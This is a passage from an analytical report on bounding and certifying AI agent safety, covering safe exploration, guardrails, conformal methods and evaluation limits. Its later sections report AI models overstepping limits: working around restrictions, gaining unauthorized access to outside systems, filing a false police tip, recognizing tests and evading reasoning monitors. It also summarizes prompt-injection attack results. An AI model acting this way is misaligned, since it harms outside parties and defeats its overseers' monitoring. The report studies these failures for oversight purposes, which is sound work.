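| The losses above | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Harm can't be undone and costs 10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.20 |
| Harm is easy to undo and costs 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Review costs 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| One review settles 25 runs | 0.9992 | 0.008 |
| The reviewer misses one unsafe case in ten | 0.978 | 0.60 |
| Refusing a safe case costs 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
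| Nobody can review | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Nobody can review, and refusing a safe case costs 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The permission threshold is higher when harm can't be undone. For the file agent, a wrong deletion with a good backup may take a few minutes to fix, in which case a 60% chance of safety is enough. Without a backup, the same deletion may require near certainty, and one agent can reasonably follow both rules.

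If each of 25 independent actions has a 98% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is about 40%. This 40% chance doesn't change the threshold for permission when losses simply add up, because the loss from reviewing all 25 actions grows at the same rate. The threshold changes when one review can settle whether every later run is safe, as it can for an agent that always does the same thing in the same state. Permitting 25 runs without checking then risks a loss of 25 × 100, compared with a loss of 2 for checking the first. The threshold also rises if a single failure ends everything, because the relevant risk is then the 40% chance of at least one failure.

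In the table, the reviewer who misses one unsafe case in ten hardly changes the permission threshold but triples the refusal threshold, to 0.60. As *a* grows without bound, even rare misses become too harmful to risk, so refusal becomes the right choice wherever safety isn't certain. Asking a human when in doubt is therefore a good policy if the potential harm is moderate, but not if it is catastrophic, unless the human is close to infallible.

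A high loss from refusing is a reason to act outside the certified set only when no reviewer is available. In that case, raising the loss from 10 to 100 lowers the permission threshold from 0.91 to 0.50. When a reviewer is available, the same increase leaves the permission threshold at 0.98 and changes only the refusal threshold.

### What the evaluator never learns

If the operator forbids everything outside the certified set, then with conjunctions and the original log, the file agent may act only in the eight states without a request. Both surviving rules, "R" and "R and B", predict no deletion in these states, so observing the agent there cannot distinguish the rules. The four states with a request and no backup would stay forbidden however many runs are observed, even if the true rule is "R and B" and all four are safe. Under this policy the certified set cannot grow in any version space,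 because accurate observations in settled states eliminate no rules.

Insisting on certainty can lose a great deal of value. Suppose a doubtful case will come up 1,000 times, nobody can review it, and the agent always does the same thing in it. Refusing every time loses 10,000 if the case is safe. Trying it once loses 100 if the case is unsafe, and shows which it is. The trial is worth making whenever *p*, the probability that the case is safe, is above 100/(100 + 10,000), or about 0.01. An evaluator who insists on certainty would refuse a case with a 90% chance of being safe, even though a chance of about 1% is enough to justify a trial.

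If the loss from an unsafe trial is a million instead, *p* has to be above 0.99, and the argument for experimenting mostly disappears. Review also weakens that argument, because a reviewer who watches what the agent proposes learns the same thing at a loss of only 2. The problem is therefore refusing everything outside the certified set. An evaluator who defers those cases to review can keep a strict permission rule and still learn. But watching can change the state. In the file agent's notation, a reviewed run at 1001 becomes a run at 1000, because somebody is present. The result applies to unattended work only if the evaluator assumes that attendance makes no difference.

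### How safe exploration expands a certified set

Safe exploration methods learn about new cases without leaving the certified set. They can do this because they measure *how* safe a case is, whereas a log of deletions records only yes or no. A case with a wide safety margin is evidence that similar cases are safe too.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt. It looks for the setting with the highest score while never trying one whose score falls below a safety threshold *h*. It needs at least one setting known to be safe, and a constant *L* that limits how fast the score can change between neighbouring settings. Each round works as follows:

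1. Compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on the score of every setting, from the noisy measurements so far.
2. Certify a new setting if some certified setting's lower bound, minus *L* times the distance between the two, is still at least *h*.
3. List the certified settings that might have the highest score, and those where a good result could certify something new. The second list uses the upper bounds.
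4. Measure the most uncertain setting on either list.

The lower bound determines which settings the method may try, and the upper bound helps determine which of those are worth measuring. If the upper bound is too high, the method may waste a measurement, but it won't try an unsafe setting as a result.

For example, suppose an operator adjusts how many minutes the file agent works between check-ins. A score below zero is unsafe, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per minute.

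| Measured at | Score is at least | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.0 | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 | 45 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 0.3 | 48 minutes |
| 48 minutes | 0.1 | 49 minutes |

The steps shrink as the margin does. If sessions of an hour are unsafe but sessions of two hours are safe, perhaps because a backup runs every 90 minutes, the method will never establish that the two-hour sessions are safe. Sui and colleagues show that this limit applies to every safe algorithm with the same information. If an algorithm can learn scores only to within ε, it can never certify a setting outside the region that such steps reach from the starting point.

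Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and, after enough rounds, it finds one within ε of the best score in the reachable region. The number of rounds needed grows with the size of that region and, ignoring slower-growing factors, with 1/ε². Sui and colleagues tested the method on film recommendations and on spinal cord stimulation, where a bad setting could hurt a patient.

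Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) later made the idea more practical in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* by separating safety from performance, because a flight controller can follow its path closely and still overshoot. Their version keeps a separate bound for each safety constraint and tries only settings that satisfy all the constraints with high probability. They used it to tune a quadrotor drone and to apply what was learned at one flying speed to another.

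SafeOpt assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, so an agent that changes its surroundings needs a stronger condition. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) counts a state as safe only if the agent can also reach it safely and return safely. For example, an agent that moves a file to the recycle bin can return by restoring the file, but it can't once it empties the bin. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the condition to environments with random outcomes, and keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic safe set that both require a safe way back.

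*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that a controller can explore everything worth exploring, up to a chosen tolerance, while following only pessimistically safe policies. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) presents a method that alternates between enlarging the safe zone and reducing the model's uncertainty until neither can improve. The method never violated a constraint in experiments on classic control tasks. Its practical version only approximates the least uncertain model, because finding it exactly is NP-hard.

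*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that choosing measurements only to find the highest score can stop the safe set from expanding before it contains the best safe setting. Choosing them only to expand the set wastes measurements on its border. Operators who judge an agent by its output should expect the safe set to stop growing too early, because their target doesn't reward finding out what else is safe.

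### The assumption that safe exploration depends on

The confidence bounds in SafeOpt are valid only if the user supplies an upper limit on the score function's norm, a measure of how complicated the function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that deriving such a limit from reasonable prior knowledge currently looks impossible in practice. The algorithm can easily try unsafe settings if the limit is too low, and it gets stuck if the limit is too high because the confidence bounds become too wide. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice, and proposes an alternative, LosBO, that doesn't use the norm.

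*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. It also notes that methods relying on *L* and a noise limit instead have a similar problem, because both are unknown and *L* is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The certified set is therefore only as reliable as the smoothness assumption behind it.

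The smoothness assumption is doubtful for agents that run on language models. Changing a road trip to a fishing trip in the prompt was enough to bring out misaligned answers in GPT-4o, even though any sensible measure of distance would put those two prompts close together. The assumption fails completely for an agent with a hidden trigger.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a version for AI agents that doesn't require observing states. If experience shows that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions has very low risk, a regulator could let agents take *T* actions in a row without supervision. Osogami argues that permission should expand only in small steps from what is already known, because testing for irreversible catastrophes in the real world is dangerous. The proposal assumes that one extra action adds little risk and that single actions are harmless under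 normal conditions. This doesn't always hold, because the file agent can delete the only copy of a file in one action. Osogami also mentions agents that behave well until a preset date. A record of shorter sequences from before that date would not show how these agents behave afterwards.

### Showing that an agent can, and showing that it cannot

A developer can also ask for permission by arguing that the agent is unable to do serious harm. Successful tests can't support that claim, because completing a task only sets a lower bound on the agent's abilities. To show that the agent can't do something, an evaluator needs an upper bound that covers every way it might succeed.

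Failed tests are weak evidence for an upper bound on what a model can do. A failed attempt to restore a file let VSLAM rule something out, because the environment determines whether restoring works. But a model that fails a test might have passed with better instructions or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities, since there is no principled way to tell whether testers got the best out of a system. Scores on many benchmarks rise steadily even though the underlying model stays the same. Assessing misuse only requires considering what people can get the system to do, but a misaligned system acting by itself might use abilities that its evaluators never found.

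*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what an inability argument has to establish:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified the strategies that could cause unacceptable harm.
2. It has designed simpler test tasks, such that a system that fails them can't carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the tasks even after training on them.
4. Such training reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
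5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system itself.

Only the third is a test result. The others are assumptions that turn the result into an upper bound, and if any of them is wrong, the bound may exclude a dangerous ability that the system has. Even so, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers relied mainly on inability arguments to show that the systems of the time couldn't cause catastrophes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected these arguments to stop being central once systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that a capable system *won't* do harm.

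An evaluator can sometimes make an agent unable to do something instead of testing whether it can, for instance by denying the file agent write access to a folder.

### Blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the cautious rule a probabilistic form. The evaluator keeps many theories of how the world works, each with a probability given the data. A guardrail blocks a proposed action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

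Their main theorem uses a number α to define "sufficiently plausible". When the theories are ranked from most to least probable, a theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If the true theory has a prior probability P, and α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by any theory in the set, for any action at any time step. This holds even if the data aren't independent.

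The proof has two steps. First, the true theory's probability is unlikely to fall far. Its inverse doesn't rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that the probability ever falls below δP is at most δ. Second, as long as the probability stays above δP, it is also above α, so the true theory remains in the plausible set and the set's maximum is at least the true value.

The number α sets how cautious the rule is. With α = 1, only the most probable theory counts. As α approaches zero, every theory that the data haven't eliminated can block an action, so the permitted actions form the strict lower approximation of the safe set.

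The file agent's two surviving conjunctions show the effect, again with equal starting odds and one false record in twenty. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, say 0.02. After one recorded non-deletion in the gap, "R" still has a probability of 0.05 and blocks the agent there. After a second, its probability falls to about 0.003 and it drops out, so the guardrail lets the agent act in all four gap states. With α at 0.001, "R" would drop out only after a third recorded non-deletion.

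For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, but an evaluator can't tell from the theorem when there is enough data.

They tested both guardrails on a simulated game with ten actions. Each action gives a random reward, and a reward above a set level causes an explosion that ends the game. The most rewarding actions are therefore also the most dangerous. The agent considers 1,024 possible reward rules and plays for up to 25 steps. The results, from 10,000 games per setting, were as follows:

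- With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. Few games ended in an explosion, and rewards were low too.
- With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Rewards rose at first, but with a harm limit of 10% per action, the explosions eventually began to reduce them.
- With middling values, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averages the theories' predictions.
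- A guardrail that knew the true rule almost eliminated explosions when the harm limit was low, but not at 10%.

Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each cause an explosion in about 93% of games. A limit for a single action must therefore account for how many actions will follow.

The low setting is so restrictive because the theorem requires a very small α. With 1,024 equally likely rules, α must be below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence, so a theory with a probability of one in 20,000 can block an action. Larger values of α gave bounds that held more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The overall rate was good because the bounds held for less dangerous actions, for which a correct bound matters least.

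Bengio and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. Nothing limits how overcautious the guardrail can be, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Calculating the probabilities and searching for the most alarming theory takes too much computation for realistic systems, so a trained network would have to approximate both, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The true theory must also be among those considered, which is the realizability assumption again, and an evaluator who doesn't know its prior probability can't be sure that α is small enough.

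With a small enough α, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the record of harm, if the true theory counts that attempt as harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data until somebody tampers with the record, so both stay in the plausible set until then.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no theory of the world. It starts with a policy (the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions) whose average risk is already acceptable. A newly trained policy may be better or more dangerous, so the method caps how much more often the agent may take an action than it did under the safe policy. It gives each action the smaller of its new probability and β times its old one, then scales the results to add up to 1.

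Suppose the file agent's safe policy deletes without asking in 1% of doubtful cases, and the new one does so in half of them:

| Action | Safe policy | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 90% | 80% | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| Leave the file alone | 9% | 18% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Delete without asking | 1% | 2% | 9% | 29% | 50% |

To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's log to estimate the risk at each cap, and adds a worst-case allowance for the next case. It starts from the safest cap and raises β, stopping before the total exceeds the user's risk limit. If every unasked deletion counts as harm and the limit is 10%, a typical log of 1,000 cases barely allows β = 5. With 100 cases, the allowance is so large that β has to stay below about 2.8, and the agent deletes in about 5% of cases, half the user's limit.

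The theorem limits the average loss to the chosen level plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one log entry were replaced. It assumes that:

- the safe policy really meets the risk limit;
- the mix of cases doesn't change;
- the operator can compute both policies' action probabilities;
- the safe policy gives some chance to every action that the new one might take.

That last assumption is a problem when the harm is irreversible, because a policy that never deletes anything produces no data on deletion. The exact weights also require too much computation, so the experiments approximate them.

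In one experiment, a learner chose which data points to label from three tabular datasets, and some points were off limits. The method kept violations at the target of 20%, and the learner sometimes predicted better than it did without the limit. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules. Moderate control slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

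"Moderate" there means a risk limit above 60%. Such a limit is reasonable when a failure wastes one evaluation, but results under it aren't evidence that the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks when a failure destroys someone's work. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so an agent could meet a 1% limit on deletions while deleting every time in one rare state. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is better suited to decisions about whether to deploy a policy than to decisions about a particular action.

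### Releasing as much as a running test allows

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, approach the same problem by looking for the most permissive rule that the evidence supports. Their main example is a hospital that runs its own medical language model and may release answers only if at most 5% of them fail an automatic check. Each answer gets a confidence score based on how often five attempts at the question agree, and the operator has to decide how high a score to require.

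The method runs a bet against each of 15 possible thresholds. The stake in each bet grows when an answer the threshold would release passes the check, and shrinks when one fails. If the threshold is unsafe, the stake doesn't grow on average, so a very large stake is strong evidence that the threshold is safe. With a 5% chance of error shared among the 15 thresholds, a threshold is certified when its stake reaches about 490 times the starting amount. At a failure limit of 20%, a threshold that releases every answer would need a little over 100 passes in a row. The method uses the most permissive certified threshold, and releases nothing until one is certified.

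The waiting time grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the distance between the failure rate and the limit. Since the margin can't exceed the limit, strict limits can take a very long time to certify.

This method keeps learning while it releases nothing, because the automatic check also covers answers that the operator withholds. That is its way around the problem of the frozen certified set, and it works for text. A deletion that never happened is harder to check. (If the check finishes before release, the operator could also simply withhold every answer that fails, so the method matters most when the result comes later.)

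The theorem shows that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below the limit plus a term that shrinks as more answers are released. This bound holds at every moment of one deployment, while many earlier methods guarantee only a long-run average. The theorem assumes that more confident answers are less likely to fail, that the model doesn't drift too fast, and that the check is correct.

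Khosravi and Huo replayed eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance and other fields, with several limits and ten repetitions each. None of the 480 runs exceeded its limit. At the limits they highlight, which range from 5% to 25%, the method released 52.7% of answers on average. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. With a 20% limit, the method released 39.4% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. In five further tests where the models kept training between rounds, none of the 100 runs exceeded its limit, and the method released at least half of the answers in each test.

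They also arranged the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders, to imitate a sudden change in the work:

| Method | Orders with a violation | Orders in which it released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| NEX-Conf, which adjusts for changing data | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

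The paper's abstract describes the method as valid and non-refusing in every test, but in this table the method released nothing in nine of the 16 orders. It couldn't fail in those nine, yet they are included in its average failure rate of 3.2%. The average across the other seven is about 7.3%.

A strict rule should stop completely when the work changes if the evidence no longer supports acting. A hospital would still need someone to answer the questions, and if a reliable person can do so cheaply, the refusals do little harm. If nobody is available, the 0.91 threshold from the start of this section applies, and the operator may have good reason to release an answer that the method would withhold.

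## What deployed agents have done outside the tested cases

Most of what an agent does on the open web has no automatic check like the one on the hospital's medical answers. In 2026 Anthropic took months to discover some of what its agents had done on other people's systems.

### Failures that surfaced months later

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

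- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee;
- getting around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

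Persistence is a problem for bounds because they cover only the behaviour the evaluator chose to record. Suppose the file agent has no permission to delete files in some folder. It could still replace a file with an empty one, or move it to a temporary folder the system clears overnight. A log of deletions would contain neither action. The user could lose the files even though the bounds correctly ruled out deletion in that folder.

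Such an action can go unnoticed for months, as the police tip did. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, Fortune reports. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The police learned of it on October 7, 81 days after the submission.

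If failures can take 81 days to surface, an evaluator can't yet count runs from the last 81 days as clean. For an agent that does ten runs a day, that excludes 810 runs, more than the 300 clean runs needed to bound the failure rate at 1%.

Picking pages at random is a sensible way to reach states that nobody thought to test. PCML does this in a simulator, but a test on the live web can cause harm that a restart won't undo.

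Some failures took even longer to find. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them by the end of July. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, among them.

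Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This doesn't rule out milder cases, such as the ones in the October report. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news item (Сизов, 2026), says a review of the models' activity that began in July found those milder cases.

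Since then Anthropic has tried to shorten the delay. Its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that in October the company cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

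Anthropic moved these runs from "permit" to "refuse", in the terms of three-way decisions. This protects outsiders, but the tests no longer produce observations of agents on the live web, where customers still use them.

### What the tests had left out

In all four cybersecurity incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A working block on internet access would have bounded the agents' actions better than any log could.

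Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. More tests of the existing kinds would not have helped, for the same reason that random testing can't find a trigger absent from the test distribution. But a person could have thought of this combination in advance, unlike a cryptographic trigger, and Anthropic now includes a test of this kind.

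Where testers did create a similar situation, failures were common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 36%. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, where few people ask Claude to attack a network.

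A single run in a given state can also be misleading. In one of the four earlier incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the environment as real. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Someone with only the original log might have concluded that the model stops in this state.

Developers usually respond to an incident by building a test for it. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time in one replication. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed such behaviours roughly 30% of the time. In every such case, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these results imply for the real world.

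OpenAI built a similar test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but it is weaker as a bound. Even 100 independent cases without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on this kind of test is below about 3%. On September 9, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

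### Agents that recognize a test

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the main findings in the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models performed about the same on most alignment evaluations. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested.

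The earlier sample-size bounds treat test runs and deployment runs as draws from the same source. If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, this assumption fails even if the tasks are identical. Suppose the file agent never deletes without asking in a run that it recognizes as a test, but does so in 20% of all other runs, including all runs in deployment:

| Tests that the agent recognizes | Deletions in the test log | Deletions in deployment |
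|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 20% |

The test log improves a hundredfold while the agent's behaviour in deployment stays the same. Behaviour can therefore get worse without the score changing. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of tests, and fail only when they don't recognize that they are being tested. If one recognizes 90% of the tests and the other 95%, their failure rates in unrecognized runs are 10% and 20%. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

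The card's summary doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra acts this way, since a model can notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The signs also miss any case where a model recognizes a test without writing so, because OpenAI's term "verbalized metagaming" refers to written reasoning about how a response will be graded.

Of the four earlier incidents, the one involving Mythos 5 differs because the model repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model's behaviour didn't change much, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the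 model's beliefs based only on what the model said. So adding "the agent says this is a test" to the features an evaluator records may not separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

Drawing tests from real work would at least make the mix of tasks closer to the mix in deployment. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

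### Permissions learned from an audit log

Many agents start with wide permissions. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, gives every session at least 15 tools by default, according to Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*. An agent asked to summarize a document can also run shell commands, start further agents and access credentials. Sidik and Rokach propose a system called AgentWarden that narrows the selection:

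1. It reads the user's first message and assigns the session to one of five task types, such as summarizing or email, or to "unknown".
2. It tells the agent only about the tools permitted for that type, and disables the others.
3. It checks each tool call before it runs, and records the blocked ones in an audit log.
4. A learning algorithm is meant to use this log to improve the choice of tools in step 2. It gains 1 point for a completed task, and loses up to 0.3 for unused tools and 5 for each blocked call.

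The evidence comes mostly from generated tasks on a running OpenClaw installation, along with 20 live sessions. The main batch had 400 harmless tasks and 100 adversarial ones. The policy learned in a simulation that assumed an agent uses a fixed fraction of the tools it has. In production testing, both trained versions offered only memory search, whatever the task, and the system fell back on handwritten rules.

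The collapse is easy to understand because training rewarded the share of offered tools that the agent uses. A policy that offers a single tool gets a perfect score as soon as the agent uses it. Sidik and Rokach report a share of about 56% in the live sessions with the learned policy, compared with 5% in the generated batch without it. The tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the policy's effect.

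AgentWarden returns one set of allowed tools but doesn't compute an upper approximation of harm. Its learned part extrapolates from a log of past use, treating a tool as worth offering if similar tasks needed it and the checks didn't block it. This doesn't determine what else the agent might do with that tool. The closest thing to a bound on harm is a short list of fixed rules, including one that blocks shell commands in the tests. People wrote these rules without deriving them from the log.

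The AgentDojo benchmark hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. Across 949 attacks, 90.3% succeeded without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. In most cases, the permitted tools were enough to carry out the attack. In rough set terms, a tool is too coarse a granule, because "send an email" covers both the message the user wants and the one the attacker wants. Bounds on harm would need further features, such as the recipient and the source of the request.

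The audit log was also incomplete. When Sidik and Rokach connected a different agent program, its shell commands ran through a local component and bypassed the checker, so analysing the log could not have revealed them.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" with classifiers that block dangerous actions as they come up. Anthropic estimates that these would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Its offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. These tools judge individual actions or transcripts, and don't compute a lower or upper bound on the agent's behaviour.

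### Counting failures without counting opportunities

One accurate record of the agent taking an action that the evaluator had ruled out refutes the bound, however many earlier runs stayed within it. To estimate how often such failures happen, the evaluator also has to know how many times the agent could have failed.

Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents comprised seven runs. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wide search gives about one in 69 million, while the UK institute's test gives about one in five. The first figure is close to meaningless as a failure rate because in most of the 481 million transcripts, the agent had no real chance to attack an outside system.

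Rates measured per response have a similar problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. If only one completion in 1,000 runs into a restriction, the model could be circumventing almost 10% of the restrictions it meets. Any cases the monitor missed would add to that rate.

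The number of missed failures is harder to estimate, but the wide search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence of how much it catches. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. If detections were independent, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. This figure also assumes that undiscovered incidents are as easy to find as the four that Anthropic already knew about when it designed the search.
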